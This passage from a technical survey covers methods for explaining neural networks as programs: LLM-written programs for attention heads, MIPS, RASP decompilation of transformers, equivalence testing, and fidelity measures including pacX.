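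Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the programs (the appendix also names OpenAI's GPT-4o). A program that did not run scored zero. The language model revised the top candidate for each head once, using examples of its best and worst predictions, and whichever version scored better on held-out sentences was kept. This cost about 150 dollars, or 9 cents per head. The score does not penalise length, so selection does not favour short programs, whereas the objective of Singh and colleagues does.

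The paper is inconsistent about how many programs there are. The body describes 1,664, one for each head in the four models, chosen from fewer than 4,000 candidates. According to the abstract, fewer than 1,000 programs reproduce the heads of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, which total 1,520. Both could be true if many heads share a program, but the paper does not explain the difference.

### Intersection-over-union

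Hayes and colleagues score a program by its intersection-over-union, or IoU, which compares the real matrix $A$ with the program's matrix $\hat{A}$. Each position in the grid holds two weights, one from each matrix. The IoU adds up the smaller of the two over all positions and divides the result by the sum of the larger ones:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{sum of the smaller weights}}{\text{sum of the larger weights}}$$

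Suppose a head produces the matrix on the left for a sentence of three tokens, and the program above produces the one on the right:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding up the smaller number in each position, row by row, gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.6. Adding up the larger number gives 1 + 1.1 + 1.3 = 3.4. The IoU is 2.6/3.4, or about 0.76.

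Because every row adds up to 1, the IoU equals $s/(2-s)$, where $s$ is the share of attention weight that the two matrices have in common. Here $s$ is 2.6/3, or 87%. An IoU of 0.70 corresponds to a shared weight of about 82%, so the IoU makes the matrices look less alike than a plain percentage of agreement would.

A program can also get part of its score without capturing anything about the model. In the example, the first token can attend only to itself, so every valid program gets the first row right. A program that spreads each token's attention evenly over the permitted tokens would score 0.59. Hayes and colleagues therefore compared their programs with uniform attention and two kinds of random attention. The best programs scored well above all three on every model.

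### How well the programs fit

Hayes and colleagues report two kinds of score for a head. One is for the intended program, which the language model wrote for that head. The other is for the best program, the one in the whole collection that scores highest on that head.

| Model | Intended program, mean IoU | Best program, mean IoU (appendix) | Best program, mean IoU (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|
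| GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | not given | not given | 0.79 |

The last two columns should agree, but they differ, and the paper does not explain why. The main text concludes that heads in larger models are easier to fit, and it reports a score for Llama-3B ten points higher than GPT-2's. But the appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as generally moderate and contrasts them with high-confidence matches in GPT-2. The programs fit BERT worst of the four models, and some of BERT's programs add patterns that the real head does not have.

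The program that best described a head was almost always one written for a different head. This was true of 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 (all but six) and 99.9% in TinyLlama (all but one). Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. It is partly because the highest of several hundred scores will usually beat any single one. But the programs written for TinyLlama's heads average only 0.28 on those heads, so the language model often failed to describe the head whose weights were in its prompt. The search is not guaranteed to find the best program, and here it missed much better Python programs that existed. Most of the success came from matching heads against a large collection of programs afterwards.

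Many of the good programs are very simple. In GPT-2, programs that attend mainly to the first token dominate the early layers, and programs based on syntax are more common in the middle layers. In Llama-3B, a few recurring programs cover nearly all layers. Such a program can score well while missing all of a head's useful work. For example, if a head puts 90% of its weight on the first token and does its useful work with the other 10%, the five-line program above still scores 0.82.

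### Putting the programs into the model

Hayes and colleagues therefore also ran an intervention test, replacing the heads' attention matrices with the programs' matrices while the model was running. They started with the heads that had the highest IoU. If the programs capture what matters, the model's output should barely change.

They measured the effect on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. Replacing 25% of the heads increased perplexity on TinyStories by as little as 16%, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 11.6. They also tested the models on six multiple-choice benchmarks about science and everyday reasoning, and found no significant loss of accuracy until they had replaced 30 to 40% of the heads. They conclude from this that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to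 30 to 40% of all heads.

Their own controls make that conclusion doubtful. In one control, each head received a program from the wrong category, such as a syntactic program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads. This shows that a bad program does damage, but not that a good one contributes anything. The more informative control removed the same heads altogether by setting their output to zero:

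| Model | Perplexity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | programs better than removal at every level | nearly the same up to about half of the heads |
| TinyLlama | the same up to about a quarter of the heads | nearly the same up to about a third of the heads |
| Llama-3B | programs better than removal at every level | programs better than removal |

GPT-2 does about as well on the benchmarks with 30 to 40% of its heads deleted as with the same heads replaced by programs. The same is true of TinyLlama at the lower end of that range. Question answering cannot show that a program captures a head's function if the model answers equally well without the head. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the first heads they replace are largely attention sinks, which put most of their weight on the first token and contribute little. They also suggest that small gains in accuracy at low replacement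 levels may come from pruning.

The benchmarks are also imprecise. Each accuracy comes from 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence, because there the programs beat removal from the start. But this test used the same kind of stories that the language model had derived the programs from.

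### Describing a model from its answers

The same procedure can explain what a model does without looking inside it. Tey and Jiang, in *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a Stanford course project, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy various houses, given their cost, size and distance to a school. A language model turned the answers into this rule:

```
if cost < 150000 and sqft > 1000 and distance > 0.2: yes
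else: no
```

The program agreed with Gemini on 87% of held-out cases. Tey and Jiang do not report how often Gemini answered "no", so a program that always outputs "no" might agree almost as often. The program rejects houses very near the school, an oddity that is easy to spot in the code. It would take more queries to tell whether Gemini has such a threshold or the program only fits the sample. When Tey and Jiang asked Gemini to pick its favourite of two numbers, a program that always returned the second one matched its choice 72% of the time.

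They also tested how well small language models can recover short hidden programs from examples. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and no special training passed 64% of the test cases on average when given 10 examples in its prompt, and 47% when given 50. A longer prompt can make a small language model's result worse, whereas extra examples given to a solver can only rule out wrong programs. In a second experiment, a language model chose its own test inputs over up to five rounds and revised its program as it went. Training raised its average pass rate from 28% to 61%, and it learned to try boundary cases such as zero and empty lists.

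### Explaining wrong answers to puzzles

LeGris and colleagues explain one wrong answer at a time. They start with a correct reference program for each ARC puzzle, written in a special-purpose language with 160 functions for handling grids. People had written these programs for 400 puzzles, and a language model supplied them for 361 more. A language model then receives the puzzle, the reference program and a wrong answer, and edits the program to produce that answer. It gets five attempts at each of three limits, which allow changes to at most two, four or eight lines. The researchers run each edited program, keep it if it reproduces the wrong answer, and delete any lines that no longer affect the output.

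In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red. The most frequent wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That program fits the first two examples but not the third, which suggests that whoever gave that answer settled on a rule before checking all the examples.

If a grid has at least ten cells, a program counts as reproducing an answer when up to two cells differ. LeGris and colleagues allow this because people sometimes click on the wrong cell. By this standard, the programs reproduce 49.1% of people's wrong answers, excluding blank grids, copies and near-misses. If every cell has to match, the figure is 42.7%. LeGris and colleagues apply the same tolerance to language models, although models don't click on cells, and give no exact-match figures for them.

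The experiment covered two openly available models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, with the second tested at three levels of reasoning effort. The effort setting controls how much text the model generates before it answers. The last two columns of the table cover only the 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models made mistakes that the method could explain.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening of the program | Errors from using the wrong feature |
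|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51.5% | 11.9 points | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54.4% | 18.6 points | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59.3% | 23.3 points | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 62.8% | 29.3 points | 43% |

The programs behind wrong answers are shorter than the reference programs, which LeGris and colleagues interpret as a tendency to oversimplify. The method makes this result more likely, because an edit can replace a line but never add one. They therefore ran the same procedure on correct answers and report only the shortening beyond that baseline. This correction works for the answers that the method can explain, but it cannot account for mistakes that make the rule more complicated, which are probably among the half of mistakes that the method misses.

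The most common mistake for both people and models was using the wrong feature, such as position instead of frequency, but they tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between their success rates across puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. With less reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B produced simpler rules, and fewer of its rules fitted any of the examples.

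Each program is based on a single output grid, and different programs can produce the same grid. LeGris and colleagues tested the method on 148 artificial errors for which they knew the true program. With up to three edits allowed, the method found a matching program for all but one error, but it recovered the true program in only about two-thirds of cases. They also did not test whether a program that reproduces a model's wrong answer on one grid predicts the same model's answer on another. The programs are therefore better evidence about broad patterns of error than about the rule behind any one answer.

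### Programs that predict an agent

Jha and colleagues do test their programs on later behaviour. Their method, ROTE, observes an agent for a number of steps, and a language model then writes up to 30 Python programs that could have produced the agent's actions. The prompt asks for programs that are concise and fast. ROTE keeps several of them and weights each program $\lambda$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\lambda \mid h) \propto p(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i \mid o_i, \lambda)$$

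Here $h$ is the recorded history, $a_i$ is the agent's action at step $i$, and $o_i$ is what the agent observed. Each step contributes a factor of $1-\epsilon$ if the program predicts the right action, and $\epsilon$ divided by the number of other possible actions if it doesn't. With six actions and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the factors are 0.9 and 0.02. A program that gets 18 of 20 steps right outweighs one that gets 15 right by $45^3$, or about 91,000 to 1, if both started with the same prior weight $p(\lambda)$. In practice, one or a few programs usually determine the prediction.

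In a grid world with coloured blocks and six possible actions, ROTE predicted about 52% of the next ten actions of agents that followed hand-written scripts. Asking a language model directly for the next action gave 34%. When people controlled the agents, the figures were 33% and 18%, and random guessing would give about 17%. Jha and colleagues describe ROTE's performance as human-level because 25 people predicting the same kind of behaviour did not do significantly better. Those 25 people had seen three extra recordings of each agent and predicted only five steps. At 33% accuracy, the program is wrong about two actions in three, so it is a weak account of what the person controlling the agent was doing.

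Jha and colleagues moved a scripted agent to a new grid without letting ROTE revise its programs. The programs kept some of their accuracy and still beat the other methods. This is stronger evidence than agreement on held-out steps in the same grid, because a program that had only memorised a path would fail in the new one.

Jha and colleagues also report that shorter programs predict better. Their evidence is that as ROTE generates more candidates, the average program gets shorter and accuracy rises. More candidates could cause both changes, so this does not establish that the shorter of two programs is the better predictor. They note that length plays no part in the likelihood, but the prior $p(\lambda)$ multiplies the language model's probabilities for every token in the program, so it tends to be lower for longer programs.

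The language model did not always write concise code when asked to. The sample program for the grid world has more than 60 lines, most of which define the possible moves and check for walls and other agents. When the agent is not standing on a block, the program picks a permitted move at random, even though the prompt specified a program without randomness.

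## Reading a program out of a network's weights

A program found by imitation reproduces a model's outputs, but two programs can have the same outputs and work differently. Suppose a network has to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. One program could sort the list and compare it with the numbers 1 to 10. Another could only check for duplicates. The two agree on every list made of the numbers 1 to 10, so matching the network's outputs on those lists can't show which program resembles it. They disagree on a list that includes an 11 and has no duplicates, which only the first program rejects.

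Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to derive a program from a network's weights and internal states. The program should match both the network's output and how the network computes it.

### MIPS

MIPS is an early automatic method of this kind, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, applied to recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a list one element at a time and keeps a set of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates after each element:

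$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $h_i$ the hidden state and $y_i$ the output, while $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks. MIPS has four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes on the task and look for the smallest one that gets every test example right.
2. Simplify its weights. Many sets of weights produce identical outputs, because the network can undo a change of coordinates in the hidden state when it reads the state. MIPS chooses coordinates in which the hidden numbers affect each other as little as possible, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
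3. Turn the network into a finite state machine, which has a fixed set of states and a table giving the next state for each input. The hidden states tend to form clusters, and MIPS labels each cluster with bits or, if the clusters lie on a regular grid, with integers.
4. Find short formulas that reproduce the tables, which is called symbolic regression, and put them into a Python loop.

For the addition of two binary numbers, the network reads one bit of each number per step, starting with the lowest. Some 10,000 recorded hidden states form four tight clusters, so two bits are enough to label them. There are 24 ways to assign the labels, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Written more compactly and with descriptive variable names, that program is:

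```
def add(first, second):
    digit, carry = 0, 0
    result = []
    for p, q in zip(first, second):
        digit, carry = p ^ q ^ carry, p + q + carry > 1
        result.append(digit)
    return result
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. To add 3 and 1, the program first reads the bits 1 and 1, so it outputs 0 and sets `carry` to 1. It then reads 1 and 0, adds the carry, and again outputs 0 and sets `carry` to 1. At the third step both input bits are 0, so it outputs the carry, 1. The result, 0, 0, 1 from the lowest bit up, is 4. The variable `carry` works like the carry in school arithmetic, and engineers call the procedure a ripple-carry adder. Michaud and colleagues also proved, partly by hand, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof applies to the network only while its hidden states stay in the four clusters.

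The simplification in step 2 makes the program much easier to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this step produced lines such as `next_a = -b+c+190`. With it, the program keeps the last five numbers in five variables and returns their sum. Both programs describe the network correctly.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 small tasks and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest language model. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Both solved 19 of the same tasks, leaving 13 that only MIPS solved and 11 that only GPT-4 Turbo solved. The conditions were unequal, since GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts and saw two lists of ten elements, while the networks trained on thousands of examples at a time. Michaud and colleagues had also removed every task that their networks could not learn perfectly. They present the result as evidence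 that the two approaches complement each other, rather than that MIPS is better.

All 30 of MIPS's failures were therefore on networks that had learned their task. It recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and it failed on the task of finding the largest number seen so far. In some cases a few entries in the extracted table were wrong, and no short formula fits a table with errors. In others, such as finding the more frequent of two digits, the network stored its running result as a continuous quantity, which has no fixed set of states.

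### RASP

A transformer looks back at all earlier tokens instead of carrying one hidden state forward, so a state machine is a poor fit for it. RASP is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav published in 2021, and its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The operation `select` compares every position with every other and returns a grid of matches, as an attention head does. For the input "b a b", selecting equal letters gives this grid:

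$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The operation `aggregate` then averages a variable over the matches in each row. If the variable is 10, 20 and 50 at the three positions, the result is 30, 20 and 30. Other operations act on each position separately, like the feed-forward layers that follow the attention heads in a transformer. A compiler called Tracr can turn RASP programs into working transformers. Turning a trained transformer into a RASP program is harder, because training does not keep the network's internal quantities separate and labelled.

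One way around this is to train a transformer that is designed to be converted into a program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted each attention head to reading a few named variables and writing a new one, according to a yes-or-no rule. Early in training a head can mix several candidate variables, but training gradually forces it to use only one, and the finished network converts directly into Python. On inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, the programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks but reached only 76% on ranking tokens by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by over 50% in the hardest setting, although a program beat one at finding names in news articles. The programs were also long. One for sorting up to eight tokens had about 300 lines, not counting the weights of its final classifier, and relied on many small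 heuristics. For instance, one head attends to a 1 when the program fills the early positions and to a 4 when it fills later ones.

These accuracies count single tokens. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) also counts complete answers. Its best standard program for frequency ranking got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of answers. Forcing the network to settle on single variables can also lower accuracy. For addition, a network that still mixed variables got 90.5% of answers right, while the program extracted from it at that moment got 14.2%.

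The code helped Lee and colleagues find an error that testing had missed. A program that counts how often each number occurs scored 100% on the test set, but when given seven copies of the number 4, it answered six. The code counts to seven correctly, but no training example had seven as its answer, so the last step has no label "7" to output. Their frequency-ranking programs are each more than 2,000 lines long. Lee and colleagues could trace particular mistakes in them but did not recover the full algorithm.

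### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, study ordinary transformers trained in the standard way. They rewrite the whole network as an equivalent program, which can be enormous, then remove every part that does not affect the network's behaviour.

The program uses a dialect called D-RASP. It starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which give the token and its position as a list of zeros with a single 1. In this dialect `select` returns scores instead of yes-or-no matches:

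$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^{\top} A\, v_k(s)$$

Here $i$ is the current position, $s$ is an earlier one (or $i$ itself), and $v_q$ and $v_k$ are the variables to compare. If both are `token`, the matrix $A$ is a table with one row and one column per token, and each entry gives how strongly one token attends to another. `aggregate` turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average. `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position, and `project` converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

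The rewriting relies on the fact that a transformer adds up the outputs of its components in a running total. The program keeps each term of that total as a separate variable. An attention head in the first layer computes its scores from the sum of a token part and a position part, and multiplying out the product gives four terms:

$$(E\,t_i + P\,p_i)^{\top} M\, (E\,t_s + P\,p_s) = t_i^{\top}E^{\top}ME\,t_s + t_i^{\top}E^{\top}MP\,p_s + p_i^{\top}P^{\top}ME\,t_s + p_i^{\top}P^{\top}MP\,p_s$$

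In this formula, $t$ and $p$ stand for `token` and `pos`, $E$ and $P$ are the tables that turn them into the network's internal numbers, and $M$ combines the head's weights. Each term on the right becomes one `select` line. For a transformer with one layer and one head, the complete program has 13 lines.

The program's length grows very quickly with depth. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000. These form 4 million pairs, and each head needs a `select` line for every pair, which adds 16 million lines. The full program for a four-layer network has 16,201,616 lines, while the program for a one-layer network with four heads has 56.

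Transformers contain a step called layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position according to their spread. Huang and colleagues have to replace it with a fixed scaling for the rewriting to be exact. If the replacement changes the model's outputs too much, the decompilation fails.

### Cutting the program down

The second stage is a large-scale intervention test. Huang and colleagues cut a connection between two components by replacing what it carries with a constant. If the network's outputs barely change, the program can do without the corresponding lines. Each connection has an adjustable gate, and training sets all the gates together to minimise the change in the network's outputs plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each connection that remains. This again trades fidelity against complexity, but the search now starts from a complete account of the network and removes parts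 of it.

Writing out 16 million lines would be impractical, so the pruning first removes connections between whole components, then individual paths through the remaining ones, and finally single `select` lines.

Fidelity here is the share of inputs on which the program and the model agree at every scored position. Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with different penalties and keep the shortest program with a fidelity of at least 90%. The finished programs average 95%.

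The last step replaces the remaining matrices and functions with named ones where possible, such as `k == q` for "attend to the same token". This worked for 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the element-wise ones. The rest remain as tables of numbers or fitted functions that a reader has to inspect, so the number of lines can be misleading. For example, the program for sorting numbers has a `select` line whose table has about 150 rows and 150 columns. Only by looking at a picture of the table can a reader see that each number attends most strongly to the next larger one in the list.

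The programs also contain some newly trained parts. Huang and colleagues fit the constants so that the pruned network reproduces the original's outputs, and they often split a feed-forward layer into simpler functions fitted the same way. These parts imitate the original network rather than being read from its weights. A program can also be sufficient without being complete, because a network could have two mechanisms for the same job and pruning could remove one of them.

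### A recovered program

One of the tasks is about nested brackets, with `a` for an opening bracket and `b` for a closing one. Brackets may be at most four deep. After each symbol, the model has to name every symbol that may come next, including an end marker if the string could stop there. From a transformer with one layer and two heads, Huang and colleagues recovered a program of four lines, shown here with descriptive names:

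```
1. shares  = aggregate(selector=none, values=token)
2. scores  = element_wise_op(shares)
3. outputs = project(scores, rule=same_symbol)
4. allowed = sigmoid(outputs)
```

Line 1 has an empty selector, so it weights all symbols so far equally and returns the share of each symbol. Every string begins with a start marker, so after "start a a b" the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for `a` and 1/4 for `b`.

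Line 2 uses these shares to compute a score for each possible next symbol. The score for `a` is positive if the share of `a` minus the share of `b` is less than four times the share of the start marker. Since the marker occurs exactly once, this means that fewer than four brackets are open. The score for `b` is positive if there are more `a`s than `b`s, and the score for the end marker is positive if there are as many `a`s as `b`s. In the example, one bracket is open, so either `a` or `b` may follow but the string may not end. After "start a a a a", the difference between the shares of `a` and `b` is 4/5, which equals four times the marker's share, so another `a` is not allowed.

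Line 3 passes each score to its symbol. Line 4 converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1, where a positive score means "allowed".

The code alone does not contain these rules, because line 2 calls a function without defining it. Huang and colleagues illustrate the function's behaviour with its outputs for 11 sample inputs. The program greatly reduces the problem, to one function of three numbers, but a person still has to work out what that function does.

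Other programs consist entirely of named operations. A transformer that copies a list of unique numbers uses two attention steps. The first records, at each position, which number came just before. The second finds the position whose preceding number equals the current one and outputs the number there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23, the second step outputs 6, because 23 came before it. Researchers had already found this mechanism, known as an induction head, by manually analyzing language models. The program also shows why the numbers have to be unique, since two positions would match if the list contained 23 twice.

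A three-line program can find the most frequent symbol in a string. Huang and colleagues derived equivalent three-line programs from the network with 56 lines and from the one with 16 million.

### Models that fail on longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They were interested in an earlier conjecture that a transformer handles longer inputs if its task has a short RASP program. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting, copying and addition, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. They counted a model as generalising if it got at least 90% of the longest inputs right. The table uses the model that generalised best for each task.

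| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic problems on which no model generalised were addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and parity (whether the number of 1s is even). Huang and colleagues conclude that models which fail on longer inputs probably rely on tangled heuristics that no short program describes. They regard the failed decompilations as a finding about transformers rather than a shortcoming of the method.

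That reading fits some of the evidence. Partway through training, one copying model was already right on 99.9% of short inputs and 81% of the longest ones, but it could not be decompiled. The finished model, which was right on 99.1% of the longest inputs, could be. But the programs also had to match the models on long inputs, where a failing model's answers may be too erratic for any short program to reproduce. Huang and colleagues therefore took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor beyond 100, and required a match only up to 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled. These three programs don't explain why the models fail on longer inputs, because they don't match the models there.

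For five formal languages, a model generalised but could not be decompiled, and these failures are harder to attribute to tangled heuristics. One of the languages consists of repetitions of "abab", which a single-layer model handled without error at every length. The models for brackets nested two, four and twelve deep could be decompiled, but the one for three deep could not. Layer normalisation was the obstacle in these cases, so the failures may reflect the limits of the method more than how the models work.

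Models that generalised were also not always the ones that could be decompiled when training was repeated. Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random starting weights for each of the eight algorithmic problems that had a generalising model. For one problem, two models could be decompiled although none of the ten generalised. For another, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

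### When two programs are the same explanation

Comparing the text of two programs is not enough to tell whether they give the same explanation. It would miss differences in the tables inside the programs, and it would treat two versions of one method as unrelated if they were written differently. In the repeated runs, all ten models for the most frequent symbol led to the same program, although the pruned networks had seven different wirings. This can happen because a program does not record which layer or head performs an operation. For reversing a list, nine models gave four different programs, and even where the wiring was the same, the tables had an average correlation of only 0.67.

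Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a definition that does not depend on the text. Two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one of them also implements the other. No one can list all such networks, so they estimate equivalence with a test called Congruity:

1. Make a variant of the first model by changing parts that do not matter for the task. The variant should still work in the same way.
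2. Check whether the first model's internal states are closer to those of its variant or to those of the second model. Closeness means how well a linear transformation can turn one set of states into the other.
3. Do the same with a variant of the second model, and repeat both comparisons $n$ times.

If $S$ is the number of times that the variant was closer, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{S}{n} - 1\right|$$

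The score is 0 when the variant is closer every time ($S = 2n$), because the internal states clearly separate the two models, and 1 when the variant is closer only half the time ($S = n$).

To check the test against known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list and two count to detect duplicates. They turned each program into 100 different transformers. Models built from the same program had high scores. A sorting program compared with a counting program scored 0.01 on average, and the four sorting programs scored 0.43 when compared with each other. This intermediate score reflects the fact that whether sorting upwards and sorting downwards are the same explanation depends on how much detail the reader cares about.

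Sun and Toneva also applied the test to language models with up to about 2.8 billion parameters, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" (the answer is "Mary"). Earlier studies had found one mechanism in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high with a GPT-2 model. Here the information about which parts of each model did not matter, which the test requires, came from those earlier studies. The test produces no program, and can only suggest that an existing explanation of a small model may hold for a larger one.

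### The size of the networks

In these experiments, researchers extracted whole programs from tiny networks. In the MIPS benchmark, the hidden state had at most 81 numbers, and for 16 of the 62 tasks it had only one. The Transformer Programs had at most six layers and read up to 16 tokens, or sentences of up to 32 words in the news task. The transformers that Huang and colleagues decompiled had one to four layers, one to four heads per layer and at most 256 numbers per token. If the largest had GPT-2's usual proportions, it would have about three million weights. Each of these transformers had learned a single artificial task.

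Programs describe single attention heads in models about a thousand times larger, but a collection of such programs does not describe how the heads work together. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are too varied. They think language models may contain small programs for particular tasks, since these models have induction heads, but they have not tried to extract any.

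## Checking that the program behaves like the model

Programs produced by solvers, language models and decompilers all need the same check. It should establish how often the program's output matches the model's, on which inputs, and whether the outputs would still match if those inputs changed.

### Fidelity and its baselines

The fidelity of a program $p$ to a model $f$ is the probability that the two give the same output for an input drawn at random from a stated distribution $D$:

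$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,p(x) = f(x)\,]$$

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define fidelity more generally as 1 minus the expected disagreement between the program and the model. Fidelity limits how far apart their accuracies on the true labels can be, because one can be right and the other wrong only on inputs where their outputs differ. At 90% fidelity, their accuracies differ by at most ten percentage points, so if the model is correct for 80% of applicants, the program is correct for between 70% and 90% of them.

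The score depends on $D$. Suppose a hospital's model has a separate rule for patients over 80, and the program omits it. If 2% of patients are over 80, the omission lowers the program's score by at most two percentage points. On a ward for the elderly, the same program could give a different output from the model for most patients. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports significant gaps in fidelity between subgroups of the same dataset, so an explanation can have a good overall score and still be poor for one group.

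A raw percentage also misleads when the model gives one answer most of the time. Suppose a bank's model rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants. The program `reject`, which ignores its input, has a fidelity of 90%. A second program, which accepts everyone above a certain income, accepts 80 of the 100 applicants whom the model accepts and 90 of the 900 whom it rejects. Its fidelity is 89%, lower than that of the program that ignores its input.

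| | Always reject | Income test |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 90% | 89% |
| Agreement on applicants the model accepts | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement on applicants the model rejects | 100% | 90% |
| Average of the two classes | 50% | 85% |
| $F_1$ score for "accept" | 0 | 0.59 |

The program that ignores its input has the highest fidelity, but scoring each class separately shows how it differs from the income test. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) suggests using an F-score in such cases, but that score depends on which class counts as positive. With "reject" as the positive class, the constant program scores 0.95 and the income test 0.94. Computing the best constant program's score for comparison takes no extra queries.

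The inputs used for scoring must also be new to the program. Labeled test inputs are easier to get for fidelity than for accuracy, because the labels are the model's own outputs. A bank has to wait years to learn who repays a loan, but it can run its model on another 10,000 applicants today. If fidelity is near 90%, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points with 10,000 random inputs, compared with about 6 points with 100. But if someone revises the program after seeing its score and then tests it on the same inputs, those inputs are no longer held out.

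### pacX

*Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Neider and Ghosh, 2020) deals with this problem by drawing new test inputs after every revision. Its method, pacX, explains one class at a time, such as "reject", within a region of inputs that the user chooses. The explanation is a logical formula that should be true for exactly the inputs in the region that the model puts in that class. The user also sets a tolerated error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The synthesiser, a SyGuS solver, works with counterexamples as before, but random tests replace the fixed set of recorded examples. In each round, a verifier draws new inputs from $D$ and runs both the solver's formula and the model on them. It sends any disagreements inside the region back to the solver as counterexamples. If there are none, pacX returns the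 formula.

When the loop ends, the probability that the formula disagrees with the model on a random input is below $\varepsilon$, with confidence at least $1-\delta$. The proof is short. Suppose the formula in round $i$ is bad, meaning that it is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ or more. One random test misses the fault with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability at most

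$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

Each round gives a bad formula another chance to slip through, so the rounds have to share the permitted failure probability. Round 1 gets $\delta/2$, round 2 gets $\delta/4$, and round $i$ gets $\delta/2^i$. These shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however long the loop runs. Setting $e^{-\varepsilon n} \le \delta/2^i$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of tests in round $i$:

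$$n_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,(i \ln 2 - \ln \delta) \right\rceil$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, round 1 needs $(0.693 + 2.996)/0.05 = 73.8$, or 74 tests. Each further round adds about 14, so round 10 needs 199. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.01 for more confidence raises the first round to only 106 tests, whereas lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 instead raises it to 369.

The number of tests required in pacX does not depend on the number of features, the size of the model or the size of the grammar. The explanation is already fixed when the verifier draws its tests. The sample bound for Pareto-optimal explanations does grow with the number of permitted diagrams, because that method uses the same sample to select a diagram and to score it.

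The guarantee is weaker than it looks when the region is small, because Neider and Ghosh measure the error over the whole distribution and count inputs outside the region as correct. If only 10% of inputs fall inside the region, a formula that is wrong on 40% of those inputs has an overall error of 4% and satisfies an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. To get a guarantee about the region itself, the user has to draw the test inputs from inside it.

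The test is also stricter than the guarantee requires. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, a formula with an error of 3% is good enough, but the test rejects it after a single disagreement with the model. Such a formula would pass all 74 tests in round 1 about 10% of the time and all 199 tests in round 10 about 0.2% of the time.

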